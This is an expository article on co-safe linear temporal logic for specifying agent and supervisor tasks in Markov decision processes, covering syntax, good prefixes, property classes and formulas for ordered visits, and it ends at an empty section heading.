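# Co-safe linear temporal logic specifications for agents and supervisors in finite Markov decision processes

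## Background: tasks, agents and Markov decision processes

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for statements about what happens over time, such as "the light eventually turns green" or "the door stays shut until somebody knocks". Computer scientists adopted it to reason about programs, and engineers now also use it to specify tasks for robots and other decision-making systems. Co-safe LTL is the part of the language whose formulas, when true, can always be confirmed after finitely many steps. For example, "visit yellow, then red" is co-safe because the task stays completed once an agent has been to a yellow place and afterwards to a red one, whatever the agent does later.

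The agent acts in a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of repeated decisions with random outcomes. At each step the agent sees its current state and picks an action, and chance then determines the next state.

### A labelled MDP with four states

A finite labelled MDP consists of

- a finite set $S$ of states;
- a finite set $A$ of actions, with a non-empty subset $A(s)$ available in each state $s$;
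- a transition function $T$, where $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ (for each available action these probabilities sum to 1 over all $s'$);
- an initial state $s_0$;
- a finite set $AP$ of atomic propositions, which are basic statements that are true or false in each state;
- a labelling $L$, which assigns to each state the set of atomic propositions true there.

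Xuan and Wang (2026), in *Optimal Constrained sc-LTL Planning in MDPs via Switching Policies*, also draw the initial state from a probability distribution. A fixed initial state is a special case and is enough here. "Markov" means that the probabilities $T$ assigns to the next state depend on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

The running example has four states (start, yellow, red and trap) and two atomic propositions, "yellow" and "red". The agent begins at start.

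| State | Label | Action | Next state, with probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| start | none | search | yellow 0.5, start 0.5 |
| start | none | shortcut | red 0.9, trap 0.1 |
| yellow | {yellow} | cross | red 0.8, trap 0.2 |
| yellow | {yellow} | back | start 1 |
| red | {red} | stay | red 1 |
| trap | none | stay | trap 1 |

For example, a delivery robot must collect a parcel in the yellow room and bring it to the red room. It may need several attempts to find the yellow room, but a failed search only takes time. One corridor leads to the red room from the hall where the robot starts, and a slightly worse one leads there from the yellow room. The robot may fall down a stairwell in either corridor. It cannot leave the red room or the stairwell (the states red and trap), so it gets only one attempt at a corridor.

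### Policies, runs and traces

A policy $\pi$ assigns a probability to each available action, given the states visited and actions taken so far. A policy is memoryless if these probabilities depend only on the current state, and deterministic if it always gives one action probability 1. "Search at start, cross at yellow" is both. "Search until you reach yellow, then go back and take the shortcut" is deterministic but not memoryless, because its action at start depends on whether yellow has been visited. A policy that chooses randomly between search and shortcut at start can be memoryless, but it is not deterministic.

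Papers differ in how they use the term "Markovian". *Probabilistic planning with formal performance guarantees for mobile service robots* (Lacerda, Faruq and colleagues, 2019) uses it to mean memoryless, whereas Xuan and Wang apply it to policies that may also depend on the number of elapsed steps.

A run is an infinite sequence $s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots$ of states and actions in which every action is available and every next state has positive probability. A run continues forever even if the task ends; for example, an agent that has reached red stays there. The MDP and a policy together determine the probability of every finite beginning of a run. This probability is the product, over all steps, of the probability that the policy picks the action and the probability that the action leads to the next state. Under "search at start, cross at yellow", the beginning start, start, yellow, red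 has probability 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.2. These products also determine the probabilities of events over infinite runs, so the satisfaction probability, which is the probability that a formula is true under a given policy, is well defined.

The trace of a run is what remains when one replaces each state by its label: $L(s_0), L(s_1), L(s_2), \ldots$ If the run passes through start, start, yellow and red and then stays in red, the trace is

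$$\emptyset,\ \emptyset,\ \{\text{yellow}\},\ \{\text{red}\},\ \{\text{red}\},\ \ldots$$

*Incentive Design for Temporal Logic Objectives* (2019) calls the same object a "word", and Xuan and Wang call it a "semantic path".

The truth of an LTL formula depends only on the trace, so the choice of labels determines which runs a formula can distinguish. An agent that searches forever without success and an agent that falls into the trap on its first move produce the same trace, an infinite sequence of empty sets, although the first had a new chance to succeed at every step and the second had none. No formula over "yellow" and "red" can therefore distinguish the two runs. To tell them apart, a designer has to add an atomic proposition such as "trapped".

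### Why a formula and not a reward

A reward function usually defines an agent's task in an MDP by assigning a number to each state or transition. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, normally discounted so that later rewards count for less. Such a reward is Markov, meaning that it does not depend on the agent's history. However, *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models* (2020) points out that people describe many tasks as a series of subtasks. The reward for a step then depends on which subtasks the agent has already completed.

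In the four-state example, an agent at start that has not yet visited yellow has to search, because the shortcut would take it to red too early and it could never leave. Once it has visited yellow and returned to start, it should take the shortcut, which reaches red with probability 0.9, compared with 0.8 for crossing from yellow. Suppose that some Markov reward, with a discount factor below 1, made this policy of "search until yellow, go back, take the shortcut" optimal. Neither the rewards nor the transition probabilities depend on the past, so the best total obtainable from start is the same on every visit. If the shortcut achieves that total after yellow, it also achieves it on the first move. Any Markov reward on these four states that makes the careful policy optimal therefore also makes it optimal to take the shortcut at once, a policy that is certain to fail because it never visits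 yellow.

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) consider three ways to define a task: a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies, and a partial ranking of finite trajectories. For each, they prove that there are environments and tasks for which no Markov reward expresses the task. One of their examples has two states with two actions in each, and the designer accepts every deterministic memoryless policy except the one that takes the second action in both states. Any reward that makes the three accepted policies optimal also makes the rejected one optimal. A looser standard, which only requires the accepted policies to score higher than the rejected one, can be met in this case. The paper also gives polynomial-time algorithms that find a suitable reward when one exists and report when none does. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*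 (2024) derives necessary and sufficient conditions for a Markov reward to express tasks in three specific classes, including tasks with several objectives.

A reward can still specify "visit yellow, then red" if the state also records whether the agent has been to yellow. Much of the machinery for co-safe formulas is a systematic way to build such a record. The record has to stay small, because the number of possible histories grows very quickly with their length. For that reason, Abel and colleagues doubt that rewards on arbitrary histories are a reasonable target for learning. In this example, a single yes-or-no entry about yellow is enough memory for the agent to choose well.

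Formulas also have practical advantages. Lacerda and colleagues, who plan for robots in office buildings, find translating a goal into rewards cumbersome and easy to get wrong. They add that discounting can make the result lose its real-world meaning, for instance when the quantity is execution time. A set of goal states avoids the translation but cannot express that one goal must come before another.

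Formulas also have a weakness, because a run either satisfies one or does not. Abel and colleagues make a similar complaint about tasks that consist only of a goal. In a grid world with a goal and a fire, such a task does not distinguish an agent that walks into the fire from one that stands still. Lacerda and colleagues, who met the problem in practice, give the example of a robot that has to check every office on a floor. One closed door makes the full task impossible, but the building's owner would still like the robot to check the other offices. They keep the formula and add a measure of progress towards satisfying it. The robot maximises the probability of full success first and progress second. This order seems right, since the measure of progress only makes sense once the formula has defined complete success.

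### The agent and the supervisor

The agent acts in the MDP. The supervisor, which may be a person, an organisation or another program, sets a task for the agent, proposes or restricts its policy, or checks its runs. Abel and colleagues make a similar distinction between a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind, and a learner, Bob, who has to carry it out. They stress that Alice may know far more about the environment than Bob can represent. They also separate what Alice wants from the signal she uses to convey it to Bob.

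The most direct way to supervise an agent is to restrict its actions. In *Permissive Supervisor Synthesis for Markov Decision Processes through Learning* (2017), supervisors switch off certain actions as the system runs, to keep the probability of a specified event within a fixed number of steps at or below a bound. An earlier design by the same researchers tracked only the sequence of actions and ruled out every path with an offending sequence. The newer supervisor also tracks the state, so it forbids less. In the four-state example, a supervisor who requires the agent to visit yellow could switch off the shortcut until the agent has done so.

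Each party may have its own formula and a threshold $\nu$, the minimum probability with which the formula must be satisfied. For example, the supervisor may want "yellow, then red" while the agent wants only "eventually red". A shortcut straight to red then satisfies the agent's formula but not the supervisor's. A policy that visits yellow first can satisfy both, but the agent has no reason of its own to prefer it.

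Researchers have posed the problem in several forms. *Incremental Control Synthesis in Probabilistic Environments with Temporal Logic Constraints* (2012) considers a single formula and looks for a policy whose satisfaction probability exceeds a given threshold or, if none is given, a policy that maximises that probability. Xuan and Wang take two co-safe formulas and maximise the probability of one while keeping the probability of the other at or above a threshold. They note that this differs from planning for the conjunction, because a policy that maximises the probability of satisfying both formulas may still leave the constrained formula below its threshold. *Efficient control of multi-agent robust MDPs through tensor trees* (2026) considers many agents, each with its own atomic propositions, under one shared formula. The probability of satisfying that formula must meet a threshold even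 if an adversary picks the transition probabilities from a permitted range.

### From program verification to planning

Logicians had studied temporal logic for some time before Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, applied it to software verification. Earlier methods described a correct program by the output it computes from its input, which does not suit an operating system that should never halt. Pnueli treated an execution as a sequence of states and concentrated on two kinds of statement: invariance, where a property holds throughout, and eventuality, where one situation always leads to another sooner or later. He also noted that the framework covers programs that drive robots. In the same year, Leslie Lamport distinguished safety properties (nothing bad happens) from liveness properties (something good happens). *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gave liveness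 a formal definition and proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. A violation of a safety property always shows within finitely many steps, so *Model Checking of Safety Properties* (Kupferman and Vardi, 2010; journal version 2001) searches for finite faulty beginnings instead of infinite faulty cycles. Conversely, a finite beginning, called a good prefix, is enough to confirm that one of their co-safety properties holds. Planning researchers found co-safety well suited to tasks that an agent can finish, and by 2019 Lacerda and colleagues could report more than eight months of combined robot operation in a project that used their MDP model in its later years. *A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes* (Sadigh, Kim and colleagues, 2014) introduced learning, using LTL tasks in MDPs whose transition probabilities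 the agent has to estimate as it acts.

A task such as "visit yellow, then red" raises three questions: how to write it as a formula, how likely a given policy is to satisfy it, and what an observer who sees only finitely many steps can establish about either the run or the policy.

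## Co-safe formulas: syntax, meaning and good prefixes

LTL formulas combine atomic propositions with "and", "or", "not" and temporal operators such as F ("eventually") and G ("always"). Syntactically co-safe formulas use only part of this vocabulary. They follow the grammar

$$\varphi ::= \text{true} \mid \text{false} \mid p \mid \neg p \mid \varphi \wedge \varphi \mid \varphi \vee \varphi \mid X\varphi \mid \varphi\, U\, \varphi$$

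where $p$ is any atomic proposition. The symbols ¬, ∧ and ∨ mean "not", "and" and "or", X means "next" and U means "until". "Eventually φ", written F φ, is short for true U φ. Negation may stand only directly in front of an atomic proposition, and G does not appear at all. Badings, Gracia and colleagues (2026), in *DARSY*, use this grammar for a tool that computes policies for systems with unknown dynamics. They leave out "false", which $p \wedge \neg p$ can replace.

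### When a formula is true

A formula is true or false at each position of a trace. Write $\sigma_i$ for the set of atomic propositions true at position $i$, counting from 0. The last column of the table uses the earlier example trace, ∅, ∅, {yellow}, {red}, {red}, …

| Formula | True at position $i$ if | In the example trace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| p | p belongs to $\sigma_i$ | yellow is true only at position 2 |
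| ¬p | p does not belong to $\sigma_i$ | ¬red is true at positions 0, 1 and 2 |
| φ ∧ ψ | φ and ψ are both true at $i$ | ¬yellow ∧ ¬red is true at positions 0 and 1 |
| φ ∨ ψ | at least one of φ and ψ is true at $i$ | yellow ∨ red is true from position 2 on |
| X φ | φ is true at $i+1$ | X yellow is true only at position 1 |
| φ U ψ | ψ is true at some $k \ge i$, and φ is true at every position from $i$ to $k-1$ | ¬red U yellow is true at positions 0, 1 and 2 |
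| F φ | φ is true at some $k \ge i$ | F yellow is true at positions 0, 1 and 2 |

"True" holds at every position and "false" at none. A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at position 0.

"Until" differs from its everyday English meaning in two ways. First, the position $k$ may be $i$ itself, in which case the left-hand side imposes nothing. For example, ¬red U yellow is immediately true on a trace that begins with {yellow}. Second, the right-hand side must eventually be true. If an agent searches forever without seeing red or yellow, its trace violates ¬red U yellow.

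### Negation and positive normal form

In full LTL, negation can stand in front of any formula. To see whether such a formula fits the grammar, one first pushes every negation inward until it reaches an atomic proposition. Geatti and Montanari (2023), in *The Safety Fragment of Temporal Logics on Infinite Sequences*, list the rules, which include

$$\neg(\varphi \wedge \psi) \equiv \neg\varphi \vee \neg\psi, \qquad \neg X\varphi \equiv X\neg\varphi, \qquad \neg(\varphi\, U\, \psi) \equiv (\neg\varphi)\, R\, (\neg\psi).$$

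The result is the positive normal form of the formula. The new operator R, "release", which Kupferman and Vardi write as V, is the dual of until. The formula φ R ψ is true at position $i$ if, for every $k \ge i$ at which ψ is false, φ is true at some position from $i$ to $k-1$. So ψ must hold up to and including the first position where φ holds, or forever if φ never holds. "Always" is a special case of release, since G φ is equivalent to false R φ. The rule for U therefore turns ¬F φ into G ¬φ.

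This is why the grammar restricts negation. If it allowed ¬ in front of F or U, it could also express G and R. For example, ¬(¬yellow U red) means "the agent does not reach red without having visited yellow first". Its positive normal form is yellow R ¬red, which is also true if the agent visits neither place, and no finite prefix of such a run confirms it. An implication also negates its premise, so "if the agent ever visits yellow, it eventually visits red" becomes G ¬yellow ∨ F red, which lies outside the grammar. But ¬G ¬red is equivalent to F red, which lies inside it, so one should check a formula against the grammar only after rewriting it in positive normal form.

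### Good prefixes and bad prefixes

Kupferman and Vardi define co-safety through finite beginnings of traces. Let $x$ be a finite sequence of sets of atomic propositions.

- $x$ is a good prefix for φ if every infinite trace that begins with $x$ satisfies φ.
- $x$ is a bad prefix for φ if no infinite trace that begins with $x$ satisfies φ.
- φ is co-safe if every trace that satisfies φ has a good prefix.
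- φ is safe if every trace that violates φ has a bad prefix.

A good prefix for φ is the same as a bad prefix for ¬φ, so φ is co-safe exactly when ¬φ is safe. Any extension of a good prefix is also good, so once a good prefix has occurred, later events cannot make φ false.

For example, ∅, ∅, {yellow} is a good prefix for F yellow. The one-element sequence {red} is a bad prefix for ¬red U yellow, because red has come before yellow. That formula is still co-safe, because co-safety only requires every trace that satisfies the formula to have a good prefix, and some traces that violate it may have bad prefixes.

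"Every infinite trace" means every infinite sequence of label sets, including those that a given MDP cannot produce. In the four-state example, an agent that enters red stays there, so every run that satisfies F red also satisfies F G red, "from some point on, always red". Yet ∅, {red} is not a good prefix for F G red, because some traces begin this way and then never contain red again. Whether a formula is co-safe therefore depends only on the formula, not on the MDP. A designer who knows that the agent cannot leave red can write F red instead of F G red.

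### Why every formula of the grammar is co-safe

The proof is an induction on the structure of the formula. It needs a statement about every position of a trace and not only about position 0:

*If a formula φ of the grammar is true at position $i$ of a trace σ, then there is a position $m \ge i$ such that φ is true at position $i$ of every trace that agrees with σ on positions 0 to $m$.*

For $i = 0$, this makes $\sigma_0, \ldots, \sigma_m$ a good prefix. We assume the statement holds for the subformulas of a formula and consider how the formula combines them.

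- **true, false, p, ¬p.** The truth of these formulas depends on $\sigma_i$ at most, so $m = i$ is enough. For "false" there is nothing to prove.
- **φ ∨ ψ.** At least one of the two is true at $i$. Its $m$ also works for the disjunction.
- **φ ∧ ψ.** Both are true at $i$, one confirmed by position $m_1$ and the other by position $m_2$. Take the larger of the two, that is, the longer prefix.
- **X φ.** Here φ is true at $i+1$. Take the $m$ that the assumption supplies for φ at that position.
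- **φ U ψ.** There is a position $k$ at which ψ is true, and φ is true at positions $i, \ldots, k-1$. The assumption supplies one position that confirms ψ at $k$ and one for each of the $k-i$ earlier obligations. Take the largest. A trace that agrees with σ up to there has ψ true at $k$ and φ true at every position before it, so φ U ψ is true at $i$.

F needs no case of its own because it is an instance of U.

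In the last case, the prefix may have to extend beyond $k$. The formula (F red) U yellow is true at position 0 of the example trace, with yellow at $k = 2$. F red must also be true at positions 0 and 1, which is certain only once red arrives at position 3. If only empty sets followed the first three labels, the trace would violate the formula.

The argument fails for G because G φ requires φ to be true at infinitely many positions, and there may be no last position among those needed to confirm this. Kupferman and Vardi also prove the dual result, which goes back to A. Prasad Sistla, that formulas in positive normal form whose only temporal operators are X and V are safe.

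The induction finds a good prefix but not always the shortest one. For F (yellow ∧ (X red ∨ X ¬red)), it finds a prefix that ends one step after yellow, although the prefix ending at yellow is already good because X red ∨ X ¬red is always true. Only the longer prefix is what Kupferman and Vardi call informative. The size of the automaton depends on whether it has to detect all good prefixes or only the informative ones.

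### Co-safe formulas outside the grammar

The theorem runs in one direction only. The formula

$$F\,\text{yellow} \wedge (G\,p \vee F\,\neg p)$$

contains G, so it is not syntactically co-safe. However, $p$ either holds forever or fails at some point, so the bracket is true on every trace and the whole formula means the same as F yellow. It is therefore co-safe. "Syntactically co-safe" describes how someone has written a formula, whereas "co-safe" describes the set of traces that satisfy it.

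Useful specifications can also be co-safe without following the grammar. For example, an agent may have to enter a building but need a permit first. A natural formula is (permit R ¬enter) ∧ F enter. It contains R, but every trace that satisfies it has a good prefix, because once the agent has obtained a permit and then entered, later events cannot violate the formula. The grammar can express the same requirement as ¬enter U (permit ∧ ¬enter ∧ F enter).

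Checking whether a formula fits the grammar takes a single pass through it. Deciding whether an arbitrary LTL formula is co-safe is much harder. Kupferman and Vardi, who generalise a result of Sistla's about safe formulas, show that the problem is PSPACE-complete. An algorithm can solve it using memory polynomial in the formula's length, but it is at least as hard as every other problem solvable in polynomial memory, and the known algorithms take exponential time in the worst case. The test checks whether ¬φ is safe, which is true exactly when φ is co-safe. It considers all traces whose every finite prefix can be extended to satisfy ¬φ. The formula ¬φ is safe exactly when all of these traces satisfy it, because any that did not would violate ¬φ without having a bad prefix.

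A designer who stays within the grammar avoids this test and can, in principle, still express every co-safe property that LTL can express. Geatti and Montanari attribute this theorem to Chang, Manna and Pnueli (1992), *Characterization of Temporal Property Classes*. Cimatti and colleagues (2022), in *A first-order logic characterization of safety and co-safety languages*, prove it again using first-order logic, which has the quantifiers "there is a time $y$ such that" and "for all times $y$". Their fragment for co-safe properties lets "there is" range over all later times but restricts "for all" to the times between two given ones. "Until" has the same form, since its "there is" can pick a position $k$ arbitrarily far ahead, while its "for all" covers only the finitely many positions before $k$.

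The theorem depends on the operator U, because X and F alone cannot express $p\,U\,q$, as Geatti and Montanari note. It also covers only properties that LTL can express. For example, every trace that satisfies "yellow holds at some even-numbered position" has a good prefix, but no LTL formula expresses this property because LTL cannot count modulo two.

### The Manna–Pnueli hierarchy

Manna and Pnueli (1990), in *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties*, call the co-safe class "guarantee". A typical member has the form F α, where α describes only the present and the past. For example, $p\,U\,q$ is equivalent to "at some moment $q$ holds, and $p$ has held at every earlier moment". Geatti and Montanari treat F α as the canonical form for all co-safe LTL formulas. A formula in this form holds if, at some moment, the history so far satisfies α.

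The other classes arise from different operators in front of such statements about the past:

- safety: G α;
- obligation: combinations of safety and guarantee formulas with "and" and "or";
- recurrence: G F α, "α holds again and again";
- persistence: F G α, "from some point on, α always holds";
- reactivity: combinations of recurrence and persistence formulas, which cover all of LTL.

Manna and Pnueli also describe the hierarchy topologically. Kupferman, in *Variations on Safety*, explains this description using a distance between traces. Two traces that first differ at position $n$ have distance $1/2^n$, so traces are close if they share a long prefix. A set of traces is open if each member has a neighbourhood contained in the set. The traces that share a good prefix form such a neighbourhood, since they all satisfy the formula. The co-safe properties are therefore exactly the open sets,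 and the safe properties are the closed ones.

### Finitary formulas

A formula that is both safe and co-safe is finitary. An example is yellow ∧ X yellow, which means "yellow now and at the next step". Its truth depends only on the first two labels of a trace, which an observer has after one transition.

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, define a formula as finitary if there is a bound $H$ such that any two traces with the same first $H$ labels either both satisfy the formula or both violate it. The horizon $n$ counts transitions, so $H$ labels correspond to $n = H - 1$.

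The bound makes a formula both safe and co-safe, because the first $H$ labels are always either a good or a bad prefix. Conversely, every formula that is both safe and co-safe has such a bound. To prove this, call a finite sequence undetermined if it is neither good nor bad, and suppose that there were undetermined sequences of every length. Every prefix of an undetermined sequence is also undetermined, so these sequences form an infinite tree. Each sequence has only finitely many one-step extensions, because $AP$ is finite. An infinite tree with finite branching contains an infinite path (König's lemma), and this path is a trace with no good or bad prefix. This is a contradiction, because a trace that satisfies a co-safe formula has a good prefix and a trace that violates a safe formula has a bad one.

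Formulas whose only temporal operator is X are finitary, and the number of nested X's gives the number of transitions to wait. Every finitary property also has such a formula, which lists its good prefixes of length $H$.

F red is co-safe but not finitary. For every $H$, a sequence of $H$ empty sets may continue with {red}, which satisfies the formula, or with empty sets forever, which violates it. So no fixed number of steps is always enough to decide whether the formula holds. F red is also not safe, because the infinite sequence of empty sets violates it without having a bad prefix. In the four-state example, endless searching and an immediate fall into the trap both produce this infinite sequence.

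A deadline makes the formula finitary. For example, "red within two transitions" is red ∨ X red ∨ X X red. This is a different task from reaching red with no deadline, because a run that first reaches red after three transitions misses the deadline. The distinction matters for checks that stop after $n$ transitions and for learning from samples.

### Six formulas sorted

For each formula, the table shows whether every trace that satisfies it has a good prefix and whether every trace that violates it has a bad one.

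| Formula | Good prefix whenever true? | Bad prefix whenever false? | Class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| yellow ∧ X yellow | yes | yes | finitary |
| ¬unsafe U goal | yes | no | co-safe (guarantee) |
| G safe | no | yes | safety |
| G safe ∧ F goal | no | no | obligation |
| G F red | no | no | recurrence |
| F G red | no | no | persistence |

The formula ¬unsafe U goal describes the reach-avoid task, in which the agent must reach a goal and avoid unsafe states on the way. A trace that reaches an unsafe state before the goal has a bad prefix. The formula is not safe, however, because a trace that avoids unsafe states but never reaches the goal violates it and has no bad prefix.

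The reach-avoid formula ¬unsafe U goal is weaker than G safe ∧ F goal because it requires safety only until the agent reaches the goal. After that, the agent may enter an unsafe state and the formula remains true. The goal may also be unsafe, because "until" requires ¬unsafe only at earlier positions. Writing ¬unsafe U (goal ∧ ¬unsafe) requires the agent to be safe at the goal too, but no co-safe formula can require safety forever. The closest substitute is to require safety for a bounded number of steps. Badings and colleagues write "safe for the first $K$ steps" as a conjunction of safe, X safe, X X safe and so on, up to $K$ nested X's. This formula is finitary and fits the grammar.

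G F red and F G red have no good or bad prefixes, because after any finite prefix the trace may stay red forever, which satisfies both formulas, or never see red again, which violates both. G safe ∧ F goal does have bad prefixes, since a single unsafe state proves a violation.

The software library Spot has a function that returns the class of an LTL formula in the Manna–Pnueli hierarchy, including the intersection of safety and guarantee.

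### How LTL over finite traces differs

LTL over finite traces (LTLf) is another way to specify tasks that end. It has the same syntax as LTL, but its formulas describe finite sequences. Wells, Kavraki and colleagues (2020) state the two changes in meaning in *LTLf Synthesis on Probabilistic Systems*: X φ requires that a next position exists, and φ U ψ requires that ψ comes true before the trace ends.

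These changes affect formulas with G and negation most. On a finite trace, G safe is true if every position is safe, so it can be confirmed when the trace ends. G F red and F G red, which differ on infinite traces, both mean that red holds at the last position. At that position, X red and X ¬red are both false, so the rule that moves negation past X no longer holds. LTLf therefore has a second operator, "weak next", which is true at the last position whatever formula it is applied to. Weak next lets a formula express "this is the last step". No formula of the co-safe grammar can do that on finite traces, because once a finite trace satisfies such a formula, every extension does too.

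A run of an MDP never ends by itself, so interpreting an LTLf formula requires a convention for which finite part of the run it describes. Wells and colleagues count a run as successful if at least one finite prefix satisfies the formula, as though the agent could declare its work complete at that moment. Under this convention, G safe requires only that the initial state be safe, because the agent could declare success there. According to Geatti and Montanari, the properties of infinite traces that LTLf can define in this way are exactly the co-safe properties that LTL can express, so the difference in expressive power disappears.

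To use standard LTL tools, Wells and colleagues make the ending explicit by adding a terminal state, an action that leads there from every other state, and an atomic proposition "alive" that is true everywhere except in the terminal state. The translated formula requires the agent to remain alive until it has satisfied the original formula and then to terminate. A co-safe formula does not need these additions. When the agent in the four-state example reaches red, the run continues and adds {red} to the trace at every step, but the first visit already guarantees F red.

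## How to write "first yellow, then red" with eventually-operators

The usual formula for "first yellow, then red" is F(yellow ∧ F red). Badings and colleagues list the same pattern with two arbitrary goals among the common specifications for their tool.

The formula F(yellow ∧ F red) is easiest to read from the inside out. F red is true at every position where red holds now or later. So yellow ∧ F red is true wherever yellow holds and red holds then or later, and the outer F requires at least one such position. On the example trace ∅, ∅, {yellow}, {red}, {red}, …, F red is true everywhere and yellow ∧ F red is true only at position 2, so the whole formula is true at position 0.

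The formula is weaker than the English phrase in two ways. The outer F doesn't constrain the positions before the one it selects, so the agent may already have visited red before reaching yellow. The inner F includes the present position, so a single step at which yellow and red are both true satisfies the formula.

### Four candidate formulas

Three other formulas are plausible translations of the same phrase. F(yellow ∧ X F red) requires red to hold at a later step than yellow. F yellow ∧ F red requires both visits, in any order. (¬red U yellow) ∧ F(yellow ∧ F red) also requires that red not hold before the first yellow.

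In the table, empty sets follow each trace for ever.

| Trace | F(yellow ∧ F red) | F(yellow ∧ X F red) | F yellow ∧ F red | (¬red U yellow) ∧ F(yellow ∧ F red) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| {yellow}, {red} | true | true | true | true |
| {red}, {yellow} | false | false | true | false |
| {yellow, red} | true | false | true | true |
| {red}, {yellow}, {red} | true | true | true | false |

In the last row, F(yellow ∧ F red) holds because yellow at position 1 is followed by red at position 2. This formula holds whatever happens at position 0, so the red there violates only ¬red U yellow.

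F(yellow ∧ X F red) implies F(yellow ∧ F red), which implies F yellow ∧ F red. The formula with "until" also implies F(yellow ∧ F red), but it neither implies F(yellow ∧ X F red) nor follows from it, as the last two rows show. A designer who wants to rule out both an early red and a simultaneous one can write

$$(\neg\text{red}\; U\; (\text{yellow} \wedge \neg\text{red})) \wedge F\,\text{red},$$

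which is true only on the first of the four traces. A plain F red is enough here because the left-hand part already keeps red from coming first. For the same reason, (¬red U yellow) ∧ F red means the same as the longer formula in the last column.

The right choice depends on the task. For the delivery robot, passing through the red room before collecting the parcel does no harm, so F(yellow ∧ X F red) is adequate. If yellow is a disinfection station and red an operating theatre, the designer wants to prevent a visit to red before yellow, so the formula needs the "until".

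In the four-state example, all four formulas have the same truth value on every run, because no state is both yellow and red and no run visits yellow after red. Any given policy therefore has the same probability of satisfying each formula. The truth values can differ only if the building changes, for instance if it gains a door out of the red room. A designer who tests a formula only in the original building will not notice if it is the wrong one.

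### More goals, avoidance and choices

For goals $g_1, \ldots, g_n$ in sequence, the nesting continues:

$$F(g_1 \wedge F(g_2 \wedge \ldots \wedge F\,g_n)).$$

Putting X in front of each inner F forces the goals to hold at different steps. Adding $\neg g_{i+1}\, U\, g_i$ for every $i$ from 1 to $n-1$ prevents a goal from holding before its predecessor has held.

The formula F(yellow ∧ F(¬yellow ∧ F yellow)) requires two separate visits to yellow, with at least one step outside yellow in between. The shorter formula F(yellow ∧ F yellow) is equivalent to F yellow, because a single step at yellow satisfies both eventually-operators. F(yellow ∧ X F yellow) requires two steps at yellow, but an agent can satisfy it by staying there for two consecutive steps.

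The standard way to specify avoidance is the reach-avoid formula ¬unsafe U goal. *Incremental Control Synthesis in Probabilistic Environments with Temporal Logic Constraints* uses the formula ¬col U end for a car that has to cross five road cells without hitting any of five pedestrians. Here "col" is a disjunction of 25 cases, one for each pedestrian and cell. The five cases for the last cell have no effect, because "end" is already true there. If pedestrians can be in that cell, the formula should be ¬col U (end ∧ ¬col).

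With two goals, the designer must also decide how long the avoidance lasts. The formula (¬unsafe U yellow) ∧ F(yellow ∧ F red) protects the agent only until it first reaches yellow. To extend the protection to red, one nests the second "until" inside the first:

$$\neg\text{unsafe}\; U\; (\text{yellow} \wedge (\neg\text{unsafe}\; U\; \text{red})).$$

Choices are simpler because F distributes over "or", so F(red ∨ green) is equivalent to F red ∨ F green. "Yellow, then red or green" is F(yellow ∧ F(red ∨ green)). F does not distribute over "and", since F(yellow ∧ red) requires both at the same position, while F yellow ∧ F red allows them at different positions. A choice can also depend on what is true at position 0. For example, (¬open ∨ F yellow) ∧ (open ∨ F red) requires the agent to reach yellow if the door is open at position 0 and red if it is closed. This formula is still in the co-safe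 grammar.

### Deadlines

Nested X's express a deadline. Write $X^i$ for $i$ X's in a row and $F^{\le n}\varphi$ for "φ within $n$ transitions":

$$F^{\le n}\varphi \;=\; \varphi \vee X\varphi \vee X^2\varphi \vee \ldots \vee X^n\varphi.$$

Written out like this, the formula contains $n(n+1)/2$ X's. The equivalent form φ ∨ X(φ ∨ X(φ ∨ …)) needs only $n$.

In an ordered task, the position of the bound matters. $F^{\le n}(\text{yellow} \wedge F\,\text{red})$ sets a deadline for yellow but none for red. For a deadline on the whole task, the time left for red has to shrink as yellow comes later:

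$$\bigvee_{i=0}^{n} X^i\,(\text{yellow} \wedge F^{\le n-i}\,\text{red}).$$

In the four-state example with $n = 2$, the only successful beginning is start, yellow, red. Going back from yellow to take the shortcut requires three transitions, so the agent must cross from yellow to meet the deadline of two, even though the shortcut is safer.

A third option is to measure the deadline from a visit to yellow, as in $F(\text{yellow} \wedge F^{\le 1}\,\text{red})$. An agent that visits yellow, goes back to start, returns to yellow and then crosses to red satisfies this formula, because its second visit to yellow meets the deadline. The formula $\neg\text{yellow}\; U\; (\text{yellow} \wedge F^{\le 1}\,\text{red})$ applies the deadline to the first visit instead. Without the deadline, the two formulas are equivalent, since a red that follows a later yellow also follows the first one.

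### Mission patterns for robots

Engineers do not have to work out these formulas from scratch for every task. In *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions*, Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues (2019) collected 245 mission requirements from 306 robotics papers and derived a catalogue of 22 patterns, each with a template formula. Their motivating example is a robot that must visit the kitchen and then the office. They suggest that an expert might write F(kitchen ∧ F office) and overlook that this formula allows the robot to enter the office first. Their correction adds ¬office U kitchen.

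Three of the movement patterns correspond to columns of the table above. "Visit" is F yellow ∧ F red, "sequenced visit" is F(yellow ∧ F red), and "ordered visit" is (¬red U yellow) ∧ F(yellow ∧ F red). The patterns do not include F(yellow ∧ X F red), probably because a single robot is never in two separate rooms at once.

A further pattern, "strict ordered visit", also forbids repeating a location before moving on to the next. Menghi and colleagues use it for a robot that fetches coffee from a machine and delivers it to an employee. For yellow and red, the co-safe grammar can express it as

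$$(\neg\text{yellow} \wedge \neg\text{red})\; U\; (\text{yellow} \wedge \neg\text{red} \wedge X(\neg\text{yellow}\; U\; \text{red})).$$

Much of the catalogue lies outside co-safe LTL, because the patrolling patterns require infinitely many visits and the patterns for reactions to events begin with G.

The evaluation also shows that a requirement written in English may be open to several interpretations. Two of the researchers independently matched 436 requirements from existing robot applications to patterns. They judged 66 inexpressible with the catalogue, and at least one of them called another 102 ambiguous. They chose different patterns for 156 (58%) of the remaining 268, which both had considered clear. That is a high rate of disagreement for people who had designed the catalogue, although some of the differing combinations may be equivalent.

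### How often people write the wrong formula

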